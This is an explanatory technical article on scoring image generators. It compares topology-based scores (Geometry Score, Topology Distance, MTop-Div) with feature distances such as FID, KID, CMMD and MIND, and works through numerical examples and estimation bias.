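# Topology-based scores and feature distances such as FID for evaluating image generators

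## Image sets as point clouds, and the failures a score should catch

An image generator is a program that produces new images resembling the ones it learned from. Most of the work on evaluation concerns two designs. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. One turns random numbers into images, and the other learns to tell those images from real ones. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. Researchers usually grade either design by collecting thousands of generated and real images and computing how far apart the two sets are. The most popular measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the averages and spreads of numbers that a trained network computes from the images. Since 2018 several groups have proposed topology-based scores,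 which compare the shape of the two sets, meaning their clusters, loops and gaps. Most of the evidence on how far the two kinds of score agree comes from people who had just proposed one of the scores, so it should be read with some care.

### From images to points

The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, are greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The 784 brightness values of one digit, listed in order, are the coordinates of a single point in a 784-dimensional space. A thousand digits give a thousand points, which together are called a *point cloud*. Larger images have more coordinates, a little over 3.1 million for a colour photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. In *Manifold Topology Divergence*, Barannikov, Trofimov and colleagues (2021) ran their score on point clouds of about that dimension.

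Most points in such a space look like static. The topological work starts from the *manifold hypothesis* that natural images lie on or near a thin, curved region with far fewer dimensions than the pixel count suggests. A distribution's *support* is the region where it produces samples, however rarely. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (Ballester, Casacuberta and Escalera, 2023) defines it exactly as the smallest closed set into which a sample falls with probability one. Nobody can inspect the support of real faces directly, so the only evidence about it is a finite cloud of examples.

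Evaluating a generator means comparing point clouds because we know its distribution, like that of the real images, only through samples. A researcher can check a classifier's answers one at a time against the correct labels, but a generator has no correct answer for any single image. A GAN also gives no usable formula for the probability of an image, though we can draw as many samples from it as we like. People can look at the samples, but Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) warn in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* that human raters tend to judge visual quality and neglect the distribution as a whole. For example, a rater who saw images one at a time would give high marks to a generator that produced the same flawless face ten thousand times.

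Comparing clouds requires distances between points, and raw pixels give poor ones. Shifting an image of a face by four pixels is barely noticeable to a viewer but changes many coordinates. Xu and colleagues tested this with two separate sets of 2,000 real photographs, shifting some of the second set by up to 4 pixels or rotating them by up to 15 degrees. When computed on raw pixels, every score in the test indicated that the moved photographs came from a different distribution, but the scores stayed almost constant when computed on features from inside a trained network.

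Those numbers are *features*, and the network that computes them is the *encoder*. FID takes 2,048 features per image from Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories. Each image's features again define one point, so a set of images is still a point cloud. The score now depends on the encoder. If two images differ only in something the encoder discards, they have the same point, and no score computed from the features can distinguish them. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) therefore counts an encoder's architecture and training as adjustable settings of the score, unless the field has settled on a standard choice.

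### What can go wrong

A *mode* is a kind of image or, more exactly, a dense region of the real cloud. In MNIST, the ten digits serve as the modes. Face datasets have no such list, so failures are harder to check on them.

*Mode dropping* means that the generator never produces some kind of image found in the real data. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2018) describes a nearly complete case, a GAN trained on MNIST that can hardly draw a 5. In *intra-mode collapse*, the generator produces every kind of image, but only in a few variants. *Black-Box Diagnosis and Calibration on GAN Intra-Mode Collapse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a digit that appears in few writing styles, and checks whether face generators repeatedly produce the same identity.

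Papers use the phrase "mode collapse" for both of these failures and for a third, in which modes merge. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines it as a generator mapping several different random inputs to the same output, and adds that complete collapse is rare while partial collapse is common. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018), in *Geometry Score*, mean a failure to capture the several modes of the data, with identical images as the extreme case. Liu and colleagues mean that different modes merge into a new mixed one, such as an animal resembling both a horse and a deer. Xu and colleagues define it as the averaging of several modes into one, but their experiment replaces all the images in a cluster with the cluster's centre, which looks more like intra-mode collapse. Later papers still differ. Räisä and colleagues test for mode collapse in the merging sense, with one wide blob laid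 over two real modes, while *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion* (2025) uses the phrase for lost variance within modes, and points to reports of it in diffusion models as well as GANs. Below, "collapse" means intra-mode collapse, "dropping" means that a kind of image is absent, and "merging" means that several modes combine into one.

*Mode invention* is the opposite of mode dropping. The generator produces kinds of image that the real data lack. A digit generator that also drew convincing letters would be inventing modes. A generator that produces the horse-deer is also inventing a mode, and if it has stopped producing plain horses and plain deer, it has dropped two modes as well. Blur and noise cause a different kind of damage. A smeared 7 is still a 7, but it lies outside the region that real 7s occupy. Barannikov and colleagues simulate this damage by adding random noise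 to photographs or erasing a random rectangle from each.

Researchers commonly sort these failures by whether they lower *fidelity*, which is how closely generated images resemble real ones, or *diversity*, which is how much of the real variety they cover. Blur and invention lower fidelity, while dropping and collapse lower diversity. Many papers measure fidelity as *precision*, roughly the share of generated images that fall within the support of the real ones, and diversity as *recall*, roughly the share of real images that fall within the support of the generated ones. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) gives a toy example with ten round blobs in the plane, five of which count as real. A generator that covers three of the five real blobs has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6, and one that covers all ten blobs has a precision of 0.5 and a recall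 of 1.

A single number can't show whether a generator draws poor images or misses part of the data. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) shows two GANs trained on MNIST with similar FIDs, 32 and 29. One draws realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other draws poor digits that seem to cover all ten. The paper, which introduced its own precision-and-recall measure, also reports that GANs tended towards sharp images and missing modes, while variational autoencoders (an older design) tended towards blurry images and better coverage.

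Wrong proportions fit the two headings less well. Suppose a generator draws all ten digits, but nine images in ten are zeros. It has dropped no digit, and its support may be correct. Sajjadi and colleagues note that such a case can be described equally well as too little coverage of the rare digits or as an excess of zeros, so they use a curve of trade-offs instead of two numbers. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) reports an experiment that removes the digits 1 to 9 with a probability that rises from 0 to 1. FID rose with the probability, but standard precision and recall, which check only supports, stayed flat until it reached 1 and those digits were gone. *TopP&R* (2023) reports the same for recall on seven artificial clusters when six of them shrink at the same time. Both papers were promoting replacements for the measures that failed, but the failure follows from the definition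 of support and doesn't depend on their choice of data.

A generator that memorised its training set and replayed it would have perfect fidelity and could have perfect diversity, because its cloud would lie exactly on top of the real one. Some generators do copy part of their training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues in 2023 trained 16 diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, drew about 1.05 million images from them and found copies of 1,280 different training images. Xu and colleagues describe the usual check, which is to keep some real images out of training and compute the score against those too. If the generated cloud is much closer to the training images than to the held-back ones, the generator has been copying.

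### Pixels or features, moments or shape

Any score that compares clouds requires two separate choices, where to measure the points (in pixels or in an encoder's features) and what to compare. FID compares *moments*, meaning each cloud's average position and its covariances, which describe how far and in which directions it spreads. The topology-based scores compare shape. Three that recur in the literature are Geometry Score (Khrulkov and Oseledets), Topology Distance (Horak, Yu and Salimi-Khorshidi, 2020), and Manifold Topology Divergence, or MTop-Div (Barannikov and colleagues).

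| | Compares moments | Compares shape |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured on raw pixels** | none of these four | Geometry Score; MTop-Div, which also depends on where the two clouds lie |
| **Measured on encoder features** | FID | Topology Distance |

The cells describe how people use the scores, but the mathematics would allow other placements. The Fréchet formula would also work on pixels, although the experiment with shifted and rotated photographs suggests why that has little appeal. Geometry Score accepts any set of points. Barannikov and colleagues deliberately use pixels so that their score needs no pretrained network and also works on 3D shapes or market data, where FID does not apply.

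A score can therefore use both topology and learned features, which matters when a paper reports that one score has beaten another. Comparing FID with Geometry Score changes both the representation of the images and the statistic computed on it. If FID wins, the encoder might be the reason, and a moment-based score on pixels might have done as badly as Geometry Score. Topology Distance and FID are easier to compare because both can start from the same Inception features, as they do in several of the experiments by Horak and colleagues. The same group also varied the representation alone, computing Topology Distance on pixels and again on features for GANs at successive stages of training on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and on CIFAR-10. The feature version separated the stages better and more consistently. The experiment was small, with 500 images per comparison, and was run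 by the score's own inventors, but its result agrees with what Xu and colleagues found for non-topological scores.

### Persistent homology on four points

All three topology-based scores define the shape of a set of separate points using *persistent homology*, which a computer can calculate. Four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 are enough to explain it. They form six pairs, with four at distance 1 along the sides and two at distance √2, about 1.41, along the diagonals.

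Given a distance t, the *Vietoris–Rips complex* at scale t has an edge between every two points no farther apart than t. It has a filled triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on in higher dimensions. It is a type of *simplicial complex*, a structure made of points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts that includes the edges and corners of every piece.

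Choosing a single t is difficult because too small a value leaves every point isolated and too large a value connects them all. The standard solution is to use every value. As t grows, the complex gains simplices and never loses any, and this growing sequence of complexes is called the *Vietoris–Rips filtration*.

At t = 0, the square's four corners are separate clusters. Nothing changes until t = 1, when all four sides enter, joining the corners into one cluster and forming a loop around an empty middle. No triangle can fill the loop yet, because any three corners of a square include a diagonal. At t = √2, both diagonals enter, along with all the triangles and the tetrahedron. These fill the loop, and nothing changes after that.

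Persistent homology turns this history into a list of intervals, the *barcode*, with one interval for each cluster, loop or cavity. An interval starts at the scale where its cluster, loop or cavity appears (its birth) and ends where the cluster merges into another or the loop or cavity fills in (its death). Here, four cluster bars, called H0 bars, start at distance 0, one for each corner. Three of them end at 1, and the fourth never ends because one cluster always remains. The loop has a single H1 bar, which starts at 1 and ends at √2, a length of about 0.41. There are no H2 bars because there are no enclosed cavities. If the bars are drawn along a horizontal distance axis, a vertical line at any scale crosses one bar for each cluster, loop or cavity present at that scale. At 1.2 it crosses one H0 bar and one H1 bar, so the complex is in one piece with one loop.

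Papers define the scale differently. Khrulkov and Oseledets draw a ball of radius ε around each point and join two points when their balls meet, so the centres are within 2ε of each other. On that scale the square's loop appears at 0.5 and fills at about 0.71. The shape is the same, but bar lengths from papers with different conventions need rescaling before comparison.

Long bars are usually the informative ones. Adding a second unit square to the right of the first, with a gap of 10 between them, gives eight H0 bars: six stop at 1, one stops at 10 when the squares join, and one never stops. The bar of length 10 shows that there are two well-separated groups. If each square stands for a kind of image and the generator drops one kind, the barcode of its output has no such bar. If instead each kind collapses to a single repeated image, the long bar remains, but the six short ones shrink to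 nothing and the loops within the squares disappear.

All this takes a lot of computation on real clouds. A thousand points have 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, each a possible triangle. Räisä and colleagues left one pair of topology-based scores out of their comparison because a single evaluation had not finished after 30 minutes on a laptop, with only 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic points in the plane. Four standard fidelity and diversity scores together took less than a tenth of a second. Geometry Score, Topology Distance and MTop-Div reduce the computation by using samples of the images and leaving out features of higher dimension than clusters or loops.

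## How FID and other feature distances work

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID as an improvement on the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier finds a clear object in each image and a wide range of objects across the set. The Inception Score uses no real images, so it can't measure whether the generated images resemble them.

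### From two sets of images to one number

The calculation starts by passing every real and generated image through Inception-v3 and keeping the 2,048 features from its last pooling layer. Images usually need resizing first. The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common software libraries resize images in different and often incorrect ways, which can produce vastly different FIDs for the same generator. They released a standard implementation, but FIDs from papers that used different software may still not be comparable.

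Next, FID computes the mean and covariance matrix of each set of features. The mean is a list of 2,048 averages, which marks the centre of the cloud. The covariance matrix is a 2,048 by 2,048 table whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature. The other entries show how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. Heusel and colleagues computed the mean and covariance for real images from the whole training set, and those for generated images from 50,000 images.

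Write m and C for the mean and covariance of the real features, and m′ and C′ for those of the generated features. Then

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

The first term is the squared distance between the two centres. In the second, Tr (the trace) sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, and the power ½ means the matrix square root, which gives CC′ when multiplied by itself. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (m − m′)² + (σ − σ′)², where σ and σ′ are the standard deviations. With many features, if the two clouds stretch along the same set of perpendicular axes, the second term is the sum of (σ − σ′)² over those axes.

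The second term also depends on correlations between features. Suppose two features each have the same mean and a variance of 1 in both sets, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and −0.8 in the generated ones. The two clouds then stretch along opposite diagonals. The variances along these diagonals are 1.8 and 0.2 for the real images and 0.2 and 1.8 for the generated ones, so the second term is 2(√1.8 − √0.2)² = 1.6.

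Heusel and colleagues justified using only means and covariances as a practical compromise. Two distributions are equal if every function in a sufficiently rich collection has the same average under both. Polynomials of the features are one such collection, and their averages are the moments. They keep the first two moments and treat the features as Gaussian because the Gaussian has the greatest entropy for a given mean and covariance, which roughly means that choosing it adds the fewest further assumptions.

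The "Fréchet" in FID refers to the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces the name to Fréchet's 1957 paper on distances between probability distributions, and distinguishes this distance from the better-known Fréchet distance between curves, which goes back to a 1906 thesis. Most researchers now call the distance behind FID the 2-Wasserstein distance. Its square is the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The FID formula gives exactly this value for two Gaussians. Wu notes that for other distributions with the same means and covariances, the formula gives a lower bound.

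### A worked case with two modes

Suppose an encoder has only one feature, and the real data form two equally common modes, centred at −3 and +3, each with variance 1. The data's overall mean is 0 and their overall variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the spread within each mode and 9 from the squared distance between each mode's centre and the overall mean.

A generator that drops the left mode has mean 3 and variance 1, so its FID is 3² + (√10 − 1)² = 9 + 4.7, or about 13.7. Roughly two thirds of that comes from the shifted mean and the rest from the smaller variance.

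Suppose instead that the generator keeps both modes but puts 90% of its images in the right one. Its mean is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 and its variance is 10 − 2.4² = 4.24. The FID is 5.76 + (√10 − √4.24)², or about 7.0. With a 99/1 split it is 12.6. The score climbs smoothly as the left mode becomes rarer, with no jump when the mode disappears, so a user can't tell from an FID of 13 whether the mode is rare or missing. Recall based on supports, by contrast, changes only when the mode disappears.

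Intra-mode collapse barely changes the FID in this example. If the generator keeps the 50/50 split but produces only one image per mode, at −3 and +3, its mean is still 0 and its variance is 9. The FID is (√10 − 3)², or about 0.03, even though the generator produces only two distinct images. The score stays low because the gap between the modes, which accounts for most of the variance, is unchanged. With real encoders, the same collapse raises the FID more because they have many features. Any uncorrelated feature that varies only within the modes, with variance 1, would add 1 to the FID if its variance fell to zero.

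In the one-dimensional example, the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the real two-mode distribution and the right-hand mode is about 14. FID's Gaussian formula gives 13.7, which is a good approximation here, but it may be less accurate for other distributions.

### KID and the cubic kernel

Inception features are not Gaussian, since they are never negative and typically about 2% of them are exactly zero. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) pointed this out in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, where they proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID). KID uses the same features as FID but fits no distribution to them. It is a type of *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a measure that relies on a *kernel*, which is a function k(x, y) that gives a similarity for any two points. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two real images, plus the average similarity between two generated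 images, minus twice the average similarity between a real and a generated image. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages agree and the result is zero.

For KID the kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y / d + 1)³

where x·y is the sum of the products of matching features and d is the number of features, 2,048. Multiplying out the cube shows what the score compares. The constant cancels, and the remaining powers of x·y leave

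KID = (3/d)‖ΔM₁‖² + (3/d²)‖ΔM₂‖² + (1/d³)‖ΔM₃‖²

Here ΔM₁ is the difference between the two sets' average features, and ΔM₂ and ΔM₃ are the differences between their average products of two and three features. KID compares means, variances and covariances, as FID does, and also skewness, which is how lopsided the clouds are. It doesn't compare anything beyond the third order. For this reason, *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which applies KID to microscope images, warns that a low value does not necessarily mean that the predictions cover the full distribution.

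In the two-mode example, the real averages of x, x² and x³ are 0, 10 and 0. A generator that drops the left mode has averages of 3, 10 and 36, so its KID with d = 1 is 3 × 9 + 0 + 36² = 1,323. The 90/10 generator's KID is 847. These scores are large because cubing magnifies a feature that runs from −3 to +3. On real Inception features, KID is much smaller, between 0.028 and 0.37 for the GANs that Bińkowski and colleagues trained on photographs of bedrooms. The ratio between the two generators' scores is more informative than their size. The 90/10 generator's score is 64% of the dropped-mode generator's under KID and 51% under FID. Almost all of the KID penalty in this example comes from the third moment, which FID ignores.

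KID's other advantage is that its estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many random samples equals the true value whatever the sample size. It is unbiased because it leaves out each image's similarity to itself. The estimate can be slightly negative when the two distributions match. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so Bińkowski and colleagues averaged over 100 draws of 1,000 images instead of comparing all 25,000 at once.

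### Why FID needs so many images

A covariance matrix for 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, all estimated from the sample. With 2,048 images or fewer, the matrix is always *rank-deficient*, meaning it shows no spread in some directions where the features do vary. Researchers therefore normally use 10,000 or 50,000 images.

FID computed from a finite sample is too high on average. Random sampling makes the estimated covariance slightly too large in some directions and too small in others, and these errors don't cancel because the formula counts both as distance. The true FID between a distribution and itself is zero, but the estimate from two samples is nearly always positive. Bińkowski and colleagues showed the size of the effect by comparing the real training and test images of CIFAR-10. With 2,000 images, KID was essentially zero but FID was large. With 10,000 images,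 the whole test set, FID was about 8.1 and still falling. They also proved that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

The offset depends on the generator, so it doesn't cancel when comparing two generators. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the expected FID from N images is close to the true value plus K/N, where K depends on how the generator's features vary. They trained two GANs of identical architecture separately, plotted FID against 1/N, and found that which GAN scored better depended on the sample size. Bińkowski and colleagues had built an artificial example with 2,048 features in which FID reliably ranked two models in the wrong order, even with 50,000 samples. Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the error, because the estimates vary very little from run to run even when they are far from the true value.

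The bias in FID matters more when the generators are better. In the bedroom experiment, with 25,000 images, real test photographs scored an FID of 2.49 and a KID of 0.000, so the 2.49 is probably almost all bias. That hardly affected a comparison in which the best GAN scored 32. But Chong and Forsyth measured an FID of 4.33 for StyleGAN, a face generator, and an offset of one or two points is a large part of that score.

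Their remedy, FID∞, computes FID at 15 sample sizes from one pool of images, fits a line against 1/N, and takes the line's value at 1/N = 0, which corresponds to infinitely many images. They preferred to correct FID rather than switch to KID, which they said had not caught on, probably because its estimates vary more.

### Optimal estimation in 2026

In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) were the first to determine how many images FID requires, for Gaussian features with one of the two distributions known exactly. With d features and n images, no estimator can avoid a random error of about √(d/n). The usual *plug-in* estimator, which puts the sample mean and covariance straight into the formula, adds a bias of up to about d²/n, so n must grow like d² to keep its error constant as d increases. For FID∞, n must grow like d to the power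 1.5, and the best possible estimator needs it to grow only like d. With 2,048 features, these come to about 4.2 million, 93,000 and 2,000. Each must be multiplied by a constant that the theory doesn't specify, so they can't be used as image counts.

The paper proposes two better estimators, VALE and RTD (Relative Taylor Debiasing). The bias in FID contains terms in 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, and the existing estimator FID∞ removes only the first. In its simplest form, FID∞ takes N images, doubles the FID from two thirds of them and subtracts the FID from the remaining third, which cancels the 1/n term. VALE extends this method by combining more sample sizes to cancel further terms, giving less weight to the noisier estimates. RTD reaches the theoretical optimum. It uses part of the sample to compute a rough covariance matrix, writes the remaining error as a series, and estimates each term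 from separate batches of images. The paper states that the RTD strategy was found in conversations with a language model, GPT 5.6 Sol Pro.

They then tested the estimators on seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. Nobody knows the true FID of a real generator, so they used an RTD estimate from 300,000 images as the reference. The table gives the average error in FID points on Inception features. VALE₂ is the version that cancels two terms.

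| Estimator | Worst-case bias, up to a constant | Error with 10,000 images | Error with 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (standard FID) | d²/n | 3.59 | 0.63 |
| FID∞ | d³/n² | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| VALE₂ | d⁴/n³ | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RTD | negligible | 101.6 | 0.08 |

VALE₂ with 10,000 images is about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. RTD is the most accurate at 50,000 images but too inaccurate to be useful at 10,000, probably because its first rough covariance matrix is then too poor for the corrections to work. Using RTD as the reference might favour RTD, but it also came first at 50,000 when the reference was FID∞ or plain FID on 300,000 images. With features from two other encoders, DINOv2 and CLIP, sometimes VALE was the most accurate and sometimes RTD was.

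The same data qualify Chong and Forsyth's conclusion that no comparison at a fixed sample size is reliable. With 50,000 images, the plug-in error averaged 0.63, but its standard deviation across the seven generators was only 0.027. Because the error was nearly the same for every generator, it would have changed the ranking only between generators whose FIDs were within about 0.1 of each other. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation was 0.13. Seven recent generators trained on the same data may have unusually similar covariances, and the error could differ more between a good generator and a collapsed one. Still, for ordinary leaderboards at 50,000 images, bias seems to be a problem mainly when scores are close.

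### Other encoders

Better estimation gets closer to the true FID, but the true FID still depends on Inception features and reduces them to a mean and a covariance. *What FID Hides* (2026) similarly points out that a group of proposals, including FID∞, address estimation or the choice of features but keep the Gaussian summary.

Critics say Inception-v3's features emphasise whatever helps to tell the ImageNet classes apart. A generator can lower its FID by matching patterns typical of those classes, with no visible gain in quality. *BRICS* (2023), a paper on image representations, therefore also reports FID on CLIP features. CLIP was trained to match images with their captions, using 400 million pairs, according to *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025). In the BRICS comparison, Projected GAN had the best FID of all the methods and the worst CLIP-FID. Both scores use the same formula, so the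 reversal came entirely from the features.

DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, is the other common substitute. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) objects that both substitutions merely change the space in which FID is measured. That is true, although the Projected GAN result suggests that the space matters a good deal. The section on human ratings covers whether the newer encoders agree better with human raters. Changing the encoder also changes the scale. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the plug-in error at 50,000 images was 0.63 points on Inception features, 6.9 on DINOv2 and 0.23 on CLIP, so an FID of 10 on DINOv2 features means something quite different from an FID of 10 on Inception features.

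### MMD on CLIP features

CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces FID's Inception features with CLIP features and its Fréchet distance with an MMD. It uses a Gaussian kernel instead of KID's cubic one. The similarity of two points is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the *bandwidth* σ. *M3-Score* (2026), which uses a similar score for radiology images, explains that the Gaussian kernel is appealing because it is *characteristic*, meaning that the true MMD is zero only if the two feature distributions are identical. The true FID and KID values can be zero even when these distributions differ.

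*Tortoise and Hare Guidance* concludes that CMMD avoids the drawbacks of FID. However, the guarantee covers only the value zero. If the bandwidth σ is much larger than the distances between points, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/2σ², and the squared MMD is close to ‖m − m′‖²/σ², so the score depends on little more than the two means. If σ is very small, almost every pair has a similarity near zero and the estimate is mostly noise. *M3-Score* deals with this by averaging over several bandwidths, scaled to the typical distance in the data.

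### The Monge Inception Distance

Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced the Monge Inception Distance (*MIND*), published by Google DeepMind in May 2026. It uses the Wasserstein distance itself, without the Gaussian approximation. Computing that distance in 2,048 dimensions is slow and needs an impractically large number of samples, but it is easy in one dimension. MIND therefore projects the real and generated features onto a random direction, sorts each set of values, pairs them in order from smallest to largest, and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for 100 to 1,000 directions, averages the results, and multiplies by three times the number of features, about 6,000, to bring the scores into the usual range of FID. The two-mode example has only one direction, so before scaling MIND would give the exact value of about 14, where FID gives 13.7.

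The distance behind MIND is zero only for identical feature distributions, and it requires no covariance matrix. Berthet and colleagues tested it on Inception features with a diffusion model trained on small ImageNet images. MIND needed 5,000 samples to distinguish generated images from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000. During training, MIND computed on 5,000 images closely tracked FID computed on 50,000. They also report that the calculation is over 100 times faster and uses a tenth of the memory. The smaller sample matters more than the faster calculation, because generating the other 45,000 images costs money, while every estimator that Chen and colleagues timed finished within about two seconds at 50,000 images.

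These results come from the paper that introduced MIND, and other scores matched some of them. In ranking five stages of training, MIND did about as well as an MMD with a Gaussian kernel and a version of FID computed along random directions. With 5,000 or more images, it also matched MMD in ordering images by the amount of blur, covering or foreign material added to them, while FID did worse. Much of the reduction in the number of images needed therefore seems to come from avoiding the full covariance matrix, which several scores do. VALE₂, published later in the year, makes FID itself usable with 10,000 images.

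MIND's clearest lead was in a test of deliberate manipulation. Berthet and colleagues started with 4,096 copies of a single image and altered each one imperceptibly so that the mean and covariance of their features approached those of the real data. FID fell to 11% of its starting value, and MMD fell to 12% despite its guarantee. MIND fell only to 31%, but that is still a large improvement in score for images that all look the same.

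## Scores that compare the shape of each cloud separately

Geometry Score, Topology Distance and the closely related Intrinsic Multi-scale Distance (IMD) turn each cloud into a short summary using only the distances between its own points, then compare the two summaries. A researcher can therefore compute the summary of the real images once and reuse it for every new generator, and points in the two clouds can have different numbers of coordinates. The drawback is that shifting the whole generated cloud away from the real one does not change any of the three scores.

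### Geometry Score

Khrulkov and Oseledets simplified the obvious way to compare two shapes, which is to compute both barcodes and measure the distance between them. They built the complex on a small random sample of the images, because a complex built on thousands of images has a huge number of simplices. They also reduced the barcode to a record of how many loops it contains at each scale, because the usual distances between barcodes are hard to compute.

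The small complex is a *witness complex*. The algorithm picks 64 images at random as *landmarks*, which become the only corners of the complex. All N images in the set then act as witnesses, which determine how to connect the landmarks. A group σ of two or three landmarks becomes an edge or a triangle at scale α if there is some witness w for which

d(w, l)² ≤ d(w, l′)² + α

for every landmark l in the group and every landmark l′ outside it. At α = 0, this joins two landmarks when some image has them as its two nearest landmarks. As α grows, the condition loosens and more edges and triangles appear. Khrulkov and Oseledets chose landmarks at random because the main alternative, which picks them one at a time by solving an optimisation problem, tends to select outliers. They acknowledge that witness complexes sometimes give the wrong topology, and say that a more reliable construction could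 easily replace them.

Persistent homology then gives the number of loops, β(α), at every scale from 0 to a maximum α_max. The *relative living time* of i loops is the share of that range in which there are exactly i of them:

RLT(i) = (total length of the scales α with β(α) = i) / α_max

Because the result depends on the landmarks, the algorithm repeats the calculation with 10,000 random choices and averages the results. The averages, MRLT(i), add up to 1, so Khrulkov and Oseledets interpret them as a probability distribution over the number of loops in the underlying shape. The score is the sum of squared differences between the real and generated distributions:

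Geometry Score = Σ (MRLT_real(i) − MRLT_gen(i))², for i from 0 to 99

The score lies between 0 and 2, and lower is better. It uses only loops, which the paper justifies by analogy with approximating a function by the first term of its Taylor series. Using only loops also means that the complex needs nothing larger than triangles.

The unit square gives a simple example of the formula, using all the points instead of landmarks and a Vietoris–Rips complex with scales from 0 to 2. A single square has one loop between scales 1 and 1.414, so RLT(1) is 0.207 and RLT(0) is 0.793. Ten squares placed far apart have ten loops over the same interval, so RLT(10) is 0.207. If a generator drops one of the ten squares, RLT(9) is 0.207 and the score is 0.207² + 0.207², or about 0.086. If it drops nine, the score is the same, because the formula treats 9 loops and 1 loop as equally different from 10. Averaging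 over random landmarks reduces this effect by spreading each distribution over neighbouring numbers of loops.

Ballester and colleagues state that the score relies on the assumption that more similar supports have more similar topology. If that holds, a high score is a sign that the generated support is wrong. A low score is weaker evidence that it is right, because very different shapes can have the same number of loops.

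The maximum scale α_max is the largest distance between two landmarks multiplied by a coefficient γ. By default γ is 1/128 divided by N/5,000, which gives 1/128 for 5,000 images and 1/256 for 10,000. If γ is too large, the complex is a single connected blob for much of the range, and the distribution shifts towards zero loops. Khrulkov and Oseledets recommend comparing sets of the same size, and they run both with the same settings. They changed the defaults in some experiments, using 32 landmarks, 2,000 repeats and a γ of 1/8 for toy data in the plane, and a γ of 1/1,000 for all 60,000 MNIST digits, where the default rule would give 1/1,536. Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the settings match. The scale of the pixel values may also matter, because the condition for joining landmarks, as printed, compares α with squared distances, while α_max is proportional to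 an unsquared distance. Storing brightness from 0 to 255 instead of from 0 to 1 would then change the score, unless the software corrects for it.

The method can handle large images because only the computation of distances between the landmarks and the other images depends on the number of pixels, and the time it takes grows in proportion to that number. Most of the time goes to the repeats. One repeat for one MNIST digit, with about 6,000 images, took about 900 milliseconds on a laptop with a 3.1 GHz processor. At that speed, 10,000 repeats take 2.5 hours. The generated images of the same digit need another 2.5 hours, and a full comparison of all ten digits would take about 50 hours. Several processors can share the repeats because they are independent, but the feature distances take only seconds to compute once the features are available.

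Khrulkov and Oseledets recommend using the score together with a measure such as FID for natural images. They don't claim that the score agrees with human judgements of image quality. For large images, they suggest that it might work well on features from a trained network instead of pixels.

### Topology Distance

Horak and colleagues did use features, and they recorded clusters instead of loops. Their encoder was Inception for most datasets and, for Fashion-MNIST, a smaller network called ResNet-18 that they trained from scratch. They compute the H0 bars of each set of features and sort the bars' lengths, or lifetimes, into a list called the *longevity vector*. Topology Distance is the Euclidean distance between the two lists:

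TD = √ Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ′ᵢ)²

where ℓᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ are the i-th lifetimes in the real and generated lists. Each list ends with one infinite lifetime, and the paper sets the difference between two infinite values to zero.

These finite lifetimes are the lengths of the links in the *minimum spanning tree*, the network with the smallest total length that connects all the points. One way to build the tree is to go through all pairs of points from the closest to the farthest, linking a pair whenever this joins two groups that are still separate. Connecting n points takes n − 1 links. Each link ends exactly one H0 bar, and every H0 bar starts at 0, so a bar's lifetime equals the length of the link that ends it. Any standard graph library can therefore compute Topology Distance.

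If the real data are the two unit squares with a gap of 10 between them, their tree has six links of length 1 and one of length 10. A generator that drops the right-hand square and draws each corner of the left-hand one twice also produces eight images. Its links have lengths 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the Topology Distance is √(4 × 1² + 9²), or about 9.2. A second generator keeps both squares but draws only one corner of each, four times, and the two corners face each other across the gap. It has six links of length 0 and one of length 10, so the Topology Distance is √6, or about 2.4.

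In this example, dropping a kind of image increases the distance more than collapse does, but the order can change with the number of images. With 250 real images of each kind, about 1 apart, a complete collapse would shorten 498 links by about 1 and give a distance of about 22. Dropping a kind would still remove only one long link, which contributes about 9. Horak and colleagues compared 500 real and 500 generated images at a time and averaged over ten groups.

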